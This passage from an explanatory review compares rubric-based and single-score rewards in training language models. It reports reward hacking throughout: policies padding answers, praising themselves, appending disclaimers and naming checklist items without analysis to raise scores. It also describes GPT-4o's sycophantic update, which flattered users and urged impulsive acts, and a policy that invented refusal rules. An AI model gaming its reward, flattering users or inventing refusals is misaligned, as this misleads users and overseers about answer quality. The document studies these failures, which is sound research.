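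A fixed rubric also doesn't always lead to a decline. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the criteria fixed in two medical runs with different training judges. With GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Some of the decline that random dropping slowed may therefore come from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

### Habits that enter through the judge

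Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a habit to one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL with a known bias in the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5b

One judge scored the answer against the rubric. A second judge set b to 1 if it found a planted habit and to 0 otherwise. The four habits were using particular words, closing warmly, praising the answer itself, and following a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bonus on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable requirements.

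In six of the eight runs, the policy exploited the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these habits were too rare on those prompts for the policy to discover in the time available.

The habits also appeared at different times. On HealthBench, the policy began exploiting the bonus for warm closings around step 68 and the bonus for self-praise around step 460. In the first 60 steps, the odds of a warm closing were about the same in answers that did well on the rubric as in those that did not (odds ratio 1.02). For self-praise, the ratio was 0.57, so it tended to appear more often in answers that did poorly. Within each dataset, the policy began exploiting the bonus sooner for habits with a higher ratio, perhaps because training suppressed them less early on.

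Exploiting the bonus could make the model perform worse. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Rubric training raised the score to 47.4 without a bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

The bonus was separate from the rubric, so the exploit did not depend on a bad or missing criterion. The same bonus could be added to a single overall score. If a rubric-trained assistant ends every answer by congratulating itself, the cause may therefore be the judge rather than the rubric.

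The experiment doesn't show how much bias a real judge adds. A judge deciding whether an answer mentions a thermometer may have less opportunity to reward a warm tone than one rating the whole answer. If so, rubrics could reduce this kind of exploitation, though they can't rule it out.

### Shared habits and habits tied to lists

Writing long answers is the clearest habit shared by models trained with and without lists of criteria. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking, and reports that length bias persists across training methods. Shan and Shao describe rubric-trained models padding answers to meet criteria for completeness. Singhal and colleagues' policies had no criteria to meet, and they also wrote longer answers.

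| Habit | Single-score training | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Grew in all three of Singhal and colleagues' settings | Nearly tripled in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run |
| Heavy formatting | More bold text and lists in Zhang and colleagues' runs | Repeated headers and placeholder lists in Yang and colleagues' runs |
| Appended disclaimers | Not measured | Disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% |
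| Named items without analysis | Not measured | Earned extra reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
| More factual claims | Not measured | Rose with the presence-based criteria met |

Policies can also collapse into a template under both rewards, though the templates differ. Liu and colleagues' single-score policy invented rules for refusing requests, while Yang and colleagues' policy filled its answers with headings. For fiction writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after standard rubric training. An alternative method using pairwise comparisons and a training curriculum lowered it to 7.52, so rubric training doesn't always make writing more repetitive.

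The reason to attribute the last three habits in the table to lists of criteria is that a disclaimer or an extra fact can satisfy a criterion of its own. Naming a concrete item without analysis earned a reward in the edit test described earlier, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that naming only the general topic lowered the reward by 0.4 points. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment often favored answers that covered many topics vaguely. Both rubrics and single scores can encourage shallow breadth, but a rubric is more likely to encourage specific names, such as "urinary tract infection", while a single score is more likely to encourage labelled sections with little in them.

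This comparison is uneven because disclaimers, bare names and factual claims were not counted in the single-score runs. In addition, most of the evidence from rubric runs comes from medicine, where any reward might encourage cautions and lists of conditions. Even the credit for bare names may come from adding up separate verdicts, since it disappeared when the same criteria all had to be met at the same time.

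## Experiments that change only how the criteria are scored

Bare names may earn credit because the criteria form a list, or because the reward adds up separate verdicts. To find out which, researchers can keep the criteria, the judge and the training method the same and change only how the verdicts become a reward. Four conditions are relevant, and each brings the reward a step closer to a checklist.

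| Condition | What the judge reads | What earns reward | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | The answer, without a list | The overall rating | Gunjal and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| One score over the list | The answer and the whole list | The overall rating | Gunjal and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
| Grouped criteria | The answer and the list in groups | Each group whose criteria are all met | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
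| Summed criteria | The answer and the list | Each criterion met | Gunjal and colleagues; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |

Replacing a bare score with a single score over a list of criteria gives the judge the list and any information it contains about the prompt. Summing scores for the individual criteria uses the same text but gives separate credit for each one.

### The same criteria, scored three ways

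*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covers the three conditions that use a list. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The model Doubao-mini supplied the rewards in every condition. For summed criteria, it marked each criterion yes or no. For grouped criteria, it read the criteria in their original wording, split into two to five groups, and passed a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. For one score over the list, it read the whole list and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers ran each condition three times with different random seeds.

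DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gold judge, scored answers on two measures. Coverage is an answer's score on HealthBench's criteria for that conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The gold judge agreed with physicians' verdicts on these criteria almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse at judging whether answers were suitably detailed or simple.

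| Model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score over the list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Training raised coverage and lowered appropriateness in all three conditions, but summing did the most damage. The share of the damage that depends on the scoring is simple to work out:

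Loss with summed criteria: 54.1 − 26.0 = 28.1

Loss with one score over the list: 54.1 − 36.7 = 17.4

Share avoided by changing the scoring: (28.1 − 17.4) / 28.1 = 38%

The same calculation for grouped criteria gives 32%. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain these results. The three runs with one score over the list were all between 36.6 and 36.8, and the three summed runs were between 24.3 and 28.4. The grouped runs varied more, but the worst of them (31.9) still beat the best summed run.

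The summed policy lost and also met fewer of the case-specific criteria than the other two policies, although its reward was the only one that credited each of them individually.

The change in scoring had much less effect on length. Summing the scores for each criterion added 8,700 characters to the average answer, and giving one score for the whole list added 7,700, so the single score avoided only about 11% of the growth. All the runs reduced the reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, which may have narrowed the gap. Even so, someone who complains that rubric-trained models write too much would have noticed little improvement.

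The paper's own method, ProRubric, groups the criteria and then has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph that ends with the failure clause described earlier. In one example, it condensed 32 criteria about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident into four paragraphs. ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, about the same as using one score for the unaltered list. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was 5,277 characters long, half the length of the summed policy's answer, and met both of the physicians' criteria.

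### How stable is the 38%?

The share changes with the size of the policy, the gold judge and the subject. The first four rows below use the physicians' criteria. The last two use different prompts and four general criteria, described later.

| Comparison | Untrained | Summed | One score over the list | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 4B policy | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 38% |
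| Medicine, 8B policy | 62.5 | 29.5 | 47.6 | 55% |
| Medicine, 4B, graded by GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 37% |
| Medicine, 4B, graded by Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 98% |
| Dialogue, 4B | 45.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 74% |
| Science, 4B | 52.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 16% |

The 98% deserves the least weight, because Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge that supplied the training rewards and measured a loss of only 8.2 points. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed the summed policy's answers where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. It also tended to favor longer answers. GPT-5.6-luna comes from a different family and gives almost the same share as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though it graded only one model of each kind.

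The result also depends on when training stops. The researchers retrained the summed and ProRubric policies and tested them every 50 steps on 300 prompts. Under summing, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps and took until step 300 to fall to 35.3, about the level summing had reached by step 50. If one score over the list behaves similarly, some of the 38% is damage that was only delayed, and a longer run might shrink the share, which would fit the proxy hypothesis.

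The other 62% could come from how the criteria were written, what they leave out, the judge's mistakes, or pressures that would also act on a bare score. It can't be attributed simply to optimizing a proxy, because the judge was still reading a list.

### Shorter answers, more restraint, different weights

The researchers tested whether length caused the loss of appropriateness, since an urgent instruction is easy to miss in a very long answer. Halving the response limit for the summed reward made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. The answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length. The test therefore shows that shortening overlong answers isn't enough, but not what would happen if the policy stayed as brief as it began.

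With a KL penalty at β = 0.01, the summed policy still wrote 12,300 characters and scored only 27.9. At β = 0.04, it wrote 4,100 characters and scored 49.3, close to the untrained model, but its gain in coverage over that model shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. The researchers take this to mean that the penalty protects appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. That slightly overstates the result, since about a third of the coverage gain remained.

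ProRubric seems to need a weaker penalty. With β at 0.01, it kept appropriateness at 48.0 and answers at 4,900 characters while raising coverage to 30.5. The summed policy didn't achieve that combination at any penalty tested. Before running the tests, the researchers predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 10 points at a β of 0.005 and by at least 5 at 0.04. The first prediction held, and the second narrowly failed, with a lead of 4.3.

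They also reweighted the summed criteria, tripling the weight of critical items, ignoring duplicates and formatting items, and penalizing needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Tripling may not have been enough, since the hard item in the earlier worked example needed more than five times the weight of an easy one before it became the better use of effort.

Fine-tuning the policy to imitate a released set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six by its rubric, had the opposite effect and raised appropriateness to 66.3. So choosing answers with a rubric doesn't have to damage them. The comparison isn't clean, because imitating good examples differs from improving the policy's own answers in more than the amount of pressure. But picking the best of six is mild selection compared with 300 steps of training, and Gao and colleagues' curve also rises before it falls.

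### What each reward credits

The researchers repeated the edit test described earlier under every scoring method, and the changes in reward show why the scoring makes a difference.

| Edit to the answer | Summed | Grouped | One score over the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
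| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so the figures are easier to compare down a column than across a row. When separate verdicts are summed, naming an item raises the reward far more than any of the other edits. When the whole list gets one score, naming an item raises the reward only about as much as a paraphrase, so the credit for bare names does come mostly from adding up separate verdicts.

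The needless test is more revealing. No criterion forbids it, so adding up the scores for each criterion gives almost no way to penalize it. A judge giving one overall rating did penalize it, using standards that weren't on the list of criteria.

Removing the key recommendation did not change any of the three rewards much, so this judge's overall rating had the same weakness that critics see in summed scores. The single score must have produced better results for another reason, perhaps because it rewarded the policy less for adding things.

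Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the summed reward by 22.7 points in medicine. Adding a bare name raised the reward by 32% as much as this material did under summing, and by 6% as much under ProRubric. But ProRubric still rewarded the material itself, so a policy can still raise its reward by adding correct advice that wasn't requested. Answers under ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters.

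The placement of the extra material made little difference to the reward. In the 35 medicine cases where the two versions were of similar length, the summed reward rose by 40.3 points when the researchers worked the material into the body of the answer and by 41.4 points when they added it at the end.

### Science, dialogue and writing

Outside medicine, the researchers had no physicians' criteria, so they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro check each answer against four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only useful material without repetition, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. Each domain had 200 prompts.

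The result in dialogue resembled the one in medicine. Summing the scores for each criterion lowered the dialogue score by 7.1 points, while using a single score for the whole list of criteria lowered it by only 1.8. Most of the drop under summing came from the criterion on useful material and repetition, which is about the most direct measure of padding in these experiments.

In science, changing the scoring hardly helped. The loss was 11.2 points with summing and 9.4 with one score over the list, and in two of the three runs with one score, the difference from summing was within the range of chance. The reason may be that the criteria already gave little credit for merely naming an item, so there was little to remove. A typical criterion requires the derivation of a threshold energy, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning it, and 195 of the 300 edits that named an item left the reward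 unchanged. The science policy lost focus by adding real content rather than by naming items.

This also helps explain why two gold judges disagreed so sharply about the science answers in the blind comparisons. Under summing, the policy's coverage of what a research question called for rose from 51.8 to 62.9. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred a trained answer, that answer passed the judge's own check for useful, unrepeated material at most 1% of the time, while the untrained model passed on 35% to 42% of the same prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the more complete answers despite their clutter, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

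ProRubric did better in science, recovering 7.5 of the 11.2 points. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, as did rewriting them one by one while keeping the sum. The combination of regrouping and rewriting seems to have mattered, so the wording of criteria probably matters too. That is still a reason to write better lists, because ProRubric's paragraphs are themselves a short list of criteria, and the reward still adds up the verdicts on them.

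In writing, by contrast, every trained policy beat the untrained model on the four general criteria, by 16.0 points with summed criteria and 24.3 with ProRubric. Training with one score for the whole list of criteria was run only once, and it gained 27.1 points, compared with 19.5 for the summed run with the same seed. The paper doesn't establish why writing differs, but suggests that writing policies may work new material into a text instead of appending it.

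The writing result is awkward for the dispute about thick concepts, because training on checklists improved writing by this measure even though good prose seems less suited to a checklist than triage does. However, a single language model did the grading, and such judges often score the output of trained policies highly. The rubrics also differed between subjects, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question in science, some with negative weights, and 27 to 32 positive ones in the others. With only four subjects, we can't tell whether the subject or the type of rubric explains the different results.

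### Incomplete lists or added-up credits?

Mahmoud and colleagues first reported that rubric-trained medical answers look better when judged with the rubric and worse when judged without it. They blamed rubrics that leave out important ways an answer can fail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames adding the criterion scores into a single reward, on the grounds that changing the scoring helps even if the rubric stays incomplete.

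One of its own experiments suggests that both are right. The researchers added the same criterion to every medical checklist, which requires the response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They then trained policies with and without it, three runs each.

| Appropriateness | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 34.2 |
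| One score over the list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion gained 8.2 points with summing and 7.4 with one score. Replacing the sum with one score gained 10.7 points without the criterion and 9.9 with it, so the two gains were nearly additive. Together, the changes recovered 18.1 of the 28.1 points lost, or 64%, so neither the incomplete list nor the summing is enough to explain the loss. Coverage didn't fall, and it rose slightly under summing.

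The added criterion had two advantages over an ordinary item. Under the researchers' weighting rule, it made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. It also covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which the test measures, so a list that includes it should do better on the test. Because of this overlap, the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric.

The judge also applied the criterion crudely. It marked the criterion as unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and for 81.7% after rubric terms were added to them. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised the figure only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among answers with added detail and rated 67.3% of them unwarranted. In practice, the criterion mainly penalized extra detail. The summed policy's answers were about 1,100 characters shorter with the criterion than without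 it.

Still, "suits the person asking" is much closer to "tactful" than to "mentions a thermometer", because scoring it requires judging the whole answer and can't be done by checking for a keyword. Adding it to the list as a separately credited item made the answers more appropriate. This is some evidence against the idea that a value stops improving answers once someone writes it down as an item, although this item left most of the judgement to the judge and didn't split the value any further.

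The two explanations are also harder to separate than they look. When the judge gives one score over the whole list, it can apply standards that the list leaves out, as it did with the needless test, so some of the 10.7 points may come from making up for an incomplete list rather than from ending separate credit. Grouping tests separate credit more cleanly because the judge still checks only the written criteria. It recovered 8.9 points, but it also makes reward harder to earn.

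### Different ways of adding up

A sum can itself work well or badly. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, kept the criteria separate and the total additive, and changed only how each criterion's score entered the total. Their judge did not return a plain yes or no. The score for each criterion was

D = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where the two probabilities are the judge's for saying that the answer does or doesn't meet the criterion. A large positive D means the judge is very sure the answer meets it. The judge is surer about some criteria than others, so items with equal weights can have very unequal effects.

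Suppose a prompt has three criteria. Answer A meets the first two and scores 4, 4 and −12. Answer B meets only the third and scores −4, −4 and 15. B wins by 7 to −4 because the judge's confidence was extremely high on the third criterion. If scores are limited to between −5 and 5, A wins by 3 to −3. These numbers are invented, but Fan and colleagues use limits of this kind, which they estimate separately from each group of answers.

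They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using GRPO and three seeds per method. The untrained model scored 43.32 on WritingBench. Training on the sum of the raw scores raised this to 45.83, the sum of the judge's probabilities to 48.53, and the sum of the limited scores to 52.24. All three rewards gave separate credit for the same criteria, but the gain from limited scores was more than three times the gain from raw scores.

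This result doesn't show that the sums in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were harmless, because that paper used yes-or-no verdicts, which have no extreme scores to limit. WritingBench scores also don't measure whether the texts became longer or more alike. But the result is a reason not to assume that every form of additive aggregation has the same drawbacks.

### What the list itself adds

In all the comparisons so far, the judge sees a list, so they test the effect of scoring items separately, not the effect of writing a value down as items. Testing the second effect requires a bare score, which the judge gives without a list. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with a bare score, and policies trained with a list did clearly better. In their main experiments, a single score over the list beat the bare score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a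 set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The single score over the list also did better overall than summing the item scores.

A further experiment separates the list of criteria from some of the information it contains. Policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when giving its one score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and answer | 23.9 |
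| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A list written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A list written by people | 34.8 |
| A list written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a good reference answer to compare against, without a list of criteria, gained 7.8 of the 12 points between the bottom and top scores. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. A list written from a reference answer added another 4.2 points, so turning the answer into criteria seems to have helped. They also tried one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every prompt. This list had no information about the particular question, and it did worse than lists written for each prompt. Most of the benefit of a rubric may come from the information it gives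 the judge about the question.

Having a list helped small judges the most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the list raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points and brought it close to the scores of policies trained with larger judges. Bare scores from a weak judge are therefore not representative of bare scores in general.

These results provide little evidence about formulaic style, and they may make the lists look better than they are. HealthBench grades answers against criteria, so a policy trained on criteria has already been trained on that kind of scoring. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this kind of score rose while appropriateness fell. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the rewards and graded the main results, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes could have benefited from them at test time too. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that was not part of training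 and found that a bare score and a single score over a list both led to severe reward hacking.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests a variant that keeps the content of each medical checklist but drops the list format. A language model rewrote each checklist as a single paragraph in the style of ProRubric, whose instructions rule out lists of terms to mention, and the judge passed or failed the whole answer. If the remaining damage came from writing the criteria as separate items, the policy trained on these paragraphs should have beaten the one trained with one score over the original list. It scored nearly the same on appropriateness, 36.9 against 36.7, and its answers averaged 9,600 characters against 10,700.

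That is evidence that the wording of the items isn't the main cause of the remaining loss, but it isn't decisive. In this run, as mentioned earlier, the policy could learn nothing from about two thirds of the groups. The paragraph also included a clause about failures, which the list lacked. And a model wrote the paragraph from a checklist, so the paragraph was probably also missing whatever the original split had lost.

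Adding a bare-score run, matched as described earlier, to the medical experiment would fill much of this gap, especially if the researchers also counted headings, disclaimers and praise. If the run scored near 37 on appropriateness, with answers of about 10,000 characters, that would mean the list had done little harm beyond that done by the separate credit. If the policy stayed close to 54 and 3,000 characters while still learning something useful, the list would be the more likely cause of the harm. A second run, in which the judge sees a reference answer but no list, would help to separate the effect of the list from that of the information it contains.

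## Deployed assistants, public votes and examination essays

Commercial assistants can't replace the missing training run that uses only a single overall score, because their developers combine many rewards, written rules and example answers. The other cases below don't isolate such a score either. But most of the experiments so far used small models and artificial judges, while these cases involve products that millions of people use and the choices ordinary users make.

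### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the updated model's answers as supportive but insincere. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

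OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. It chooses the signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users click one button to rate a whole answer and are given no criteria, so this signal was close to a single-score reward.

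OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while users' thumbs ratings score it two points above. If the primary signal starts with all the weight and one change moves 20% of the weight to thumbs ratings, the flattering answer still loses by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If a second change moves another 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. Either change would look harmless by itself, but together they make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

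The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a training run without the thumbs signal. The episode fits the proxy hypothesis, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

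The tests before launch missed the problem for two reasons. OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the model had just been trained with those ratings as a reward. The trial was therefore partly measuring what the model had been trained on, whereas a gold judge has to stay out of training. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

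The company's written guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. That rule did not prevent the failure, and the company did not test at launch whether the model followed it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

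### Length and formatting in public votes

OpenAI's thumbs data are private, but similar judgements are public. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, estimated how much the votes depend on length and formatting.

The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula that developers also use for reward models, except that each model gets one fixed strength β in place of a separate score for each answer. LMSYS added a term for each feature of style:

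P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β_A − β_B + Σ γₖzₖ]))

Here zₖ is the difference between the two answers' values for feature k, divided by the sum of those values and put on a common scale. Because of the division, 20 extra tokens count for much more beside a 20-token answer than beside a 500-token one. The regression finds the strengths β and the style effects γ that best fit the votes. If the effect of length is positive, the regression attributes part of a wordy model's success to the length of its answers, which lowers the model's β.

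| Feature | Effect with all four features | Effect with formatting only | Effect with length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | |

Length mattered far more than the other features. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit of length on the common scale gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, while one extra unit of bold text gives it a 50.5% chance. The effect of lists looks more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Most of that apparent effect probably comes from long answers having more lists.

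Adjusting for style changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model at the time, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first, so style can't explain every high rank.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found the same preferences on a separate platform, where people compared two answers in the middle of their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write at length, dropped from 1st to 4th when the regression adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, rose from 9th to 5th when the regression adjusted for markdown.

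These votes seem to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, in which people tended to prefer the shorter answer. But that experiment tried to change only length, while LMSYS admits that its regression can't separate length from quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

Scale AI also found that people were more likely to choose answers that took longer to load, though they probably didn't prefer the wait itself. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a slow answer with careful thought, or that the regression leaves out some other difference between the models. The estimated effect of length also calls for caution, because it could be partly an effect of something else.

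Unlike the public votes, most of the LLM judges that Soumik tested responded more to markdown than to length. If those patterns carry over into training, a policy trained on public votes should first become wordy, and one trained against such a judge should first become heavily formatted. Both rewards would be overall verdicts, so single-score rewards probably produce several styles rather than one.

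### Tone, emojis and current practice

Arena later added emojis and tone to the regression, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Positive tone still had a strong effect in a version of the regression without formatting. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a model to insult them as a joke.

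Like the GPT-4o trial, this suggests that ordinary users reward warmth. But the tone labels cover everything from mild friendliness to extreme enthusiasm and don't separate praise for the user from general cheerfulness. The joke insults also show that people want a tone that suits the request.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports fairly stable style effects in data from April to July 2025. The site still uses style control, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The search ranking is an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that it went back to the formula without style control in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two more biases it had found in votes from a new kind of comparison, which favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.

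Each correction addresses only a bias that somebody has already noticed, and removing the effect of length or bold text from a reward model has the same weakness. The votes are now also used for automatic scoring. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a service that ranks models using reward models based on users' preferences. Unless these reward models correct for style, they could inherit the preference for long and cheerful answers.

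### A Llama 4 variant for the leaderboard

A developer can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta also tested a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the public leaderboard. According to the leaderboard site's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Meta had customized this version to optimize for human preference and should have made that clearer.

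Meta's launch post, which Willison also quotes, advertised the leaderboard score of 1417 and attributed it to an experimental chat version. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models, but that Meta gave no indication that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model.

The site then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. The ordinary version of Maverick ranked only 32nd when it joined the leaderboard. The experimental version dropped when Arena adjusted the ranking for tone and emojis as well as formatting, so it probably won some of its votes because of its style.

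A model tuned for overall preference thus had most of the habits that the regressions link to votes, as the proxy hypothesis predicts. But Meta told reporters only that the version was optimized for chat. Meta could have used a reward model, example answers, a rubric or some combination, so the case shows what tuning for votes can produce but not which kind of reward produced it.

Arena has since tightened its policy. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires companies that make a model available there before general release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Companies may still test several variants privately. If a company then releases the variant with the most votes, it is doing best-of-n sampling on whole models instead of answers, which favors whatever voters like even if no reward in training favored it.

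### Written rules against praise and length

Developers also use written criteria to get rid of these habits. In the technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a training stage in which the model compares pairs of answers against written criteria. One rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" Another forbids explaining why the answer is good.

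These are absence-based criteria, which carried little weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed. They target behaviours that appeared in earlier experiments without a checklist, such as the self-praise in Liu and colleagues' single-score runs. If a rubric can include a rule against empty praise, and the policy gains reward by following it, then lists can reduce formulaic writing as well as add to it. Critics of itemization therefore need to specify which lists cause the harm.

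Moonshot acknowledges in its report that its criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they also discourage disclaimers and hedging. A policy could also satisfy a rule against opening with a compliment by moving the compliment to the second sentence. And the existence of a rule doesn't show how much it affected the finished model's behaviour.

OpenAI now applies a length adjustment to HealthBench, the benchmark behind many of the medical results above. Some of the physicians' criteria already dealt with wordiness, like the one about emergency referrals in the fever case, but an adjustment can also cover conversations whose criteria never mention length. This supports both sides of the dispute. A developer can write a rule against padding, but there would be little need for one if the checklists had not been giving long answers an advantage.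 The adjustment corrects a benchmark score, and it affects a policy's training only if a developer puts it into the reward.

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode was similar. The company said it would steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in its standing instructions, and add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Users' overall verdicts had not revealed the failure, and part of the remedy was to check for that one fault separately.

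These rules target faults that are easy to recognize. They don't break kindness or tact into parts, and an answer could obey all of them and still be cold. They are evidence that written criteria can remove bad habits, which is a weaker claim than saying the criteria can capture a value.

### Essays marked by impression and by criteria

Teachers and examiners had a version of this dispute before chat assistants existed. In 2005, the SAT, an admissions test for American colleges, added a short essay. Each reader gave the essay a single score from 1 to 6 based on overall impression. Readers had a general scoring guide but no list of points for each question.

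Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the lengths and scores of sample essays published by the College Board, the test's owner. He said that someone who marked them by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. The College Board replied that longer essays tend to earn higher marks because they develop their ideas more fully.

Perelman's samples can't show whether length itself raised scores, because he had no pairs of essays that differed only in length. Sample essays may also overstate the connection between length and score, since an examining body is likely to choose clear illustrations of each score. The College Board could be right about why readers preferred long essays, but students who learned of the pattern could still fill the page without developing their ideas.

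In education, the opposite complaint is just as familiar. Harry Torrance, a British assessment researcher, argued in 2007 that explicit criteria had come to dominate learning in colleges and workplace training. Colleges published the criteria to make assessment clearer and fairer, and tutors then coached students through them one by one. Torrance called the result "criteria compliance" and thought it was replacing learning.

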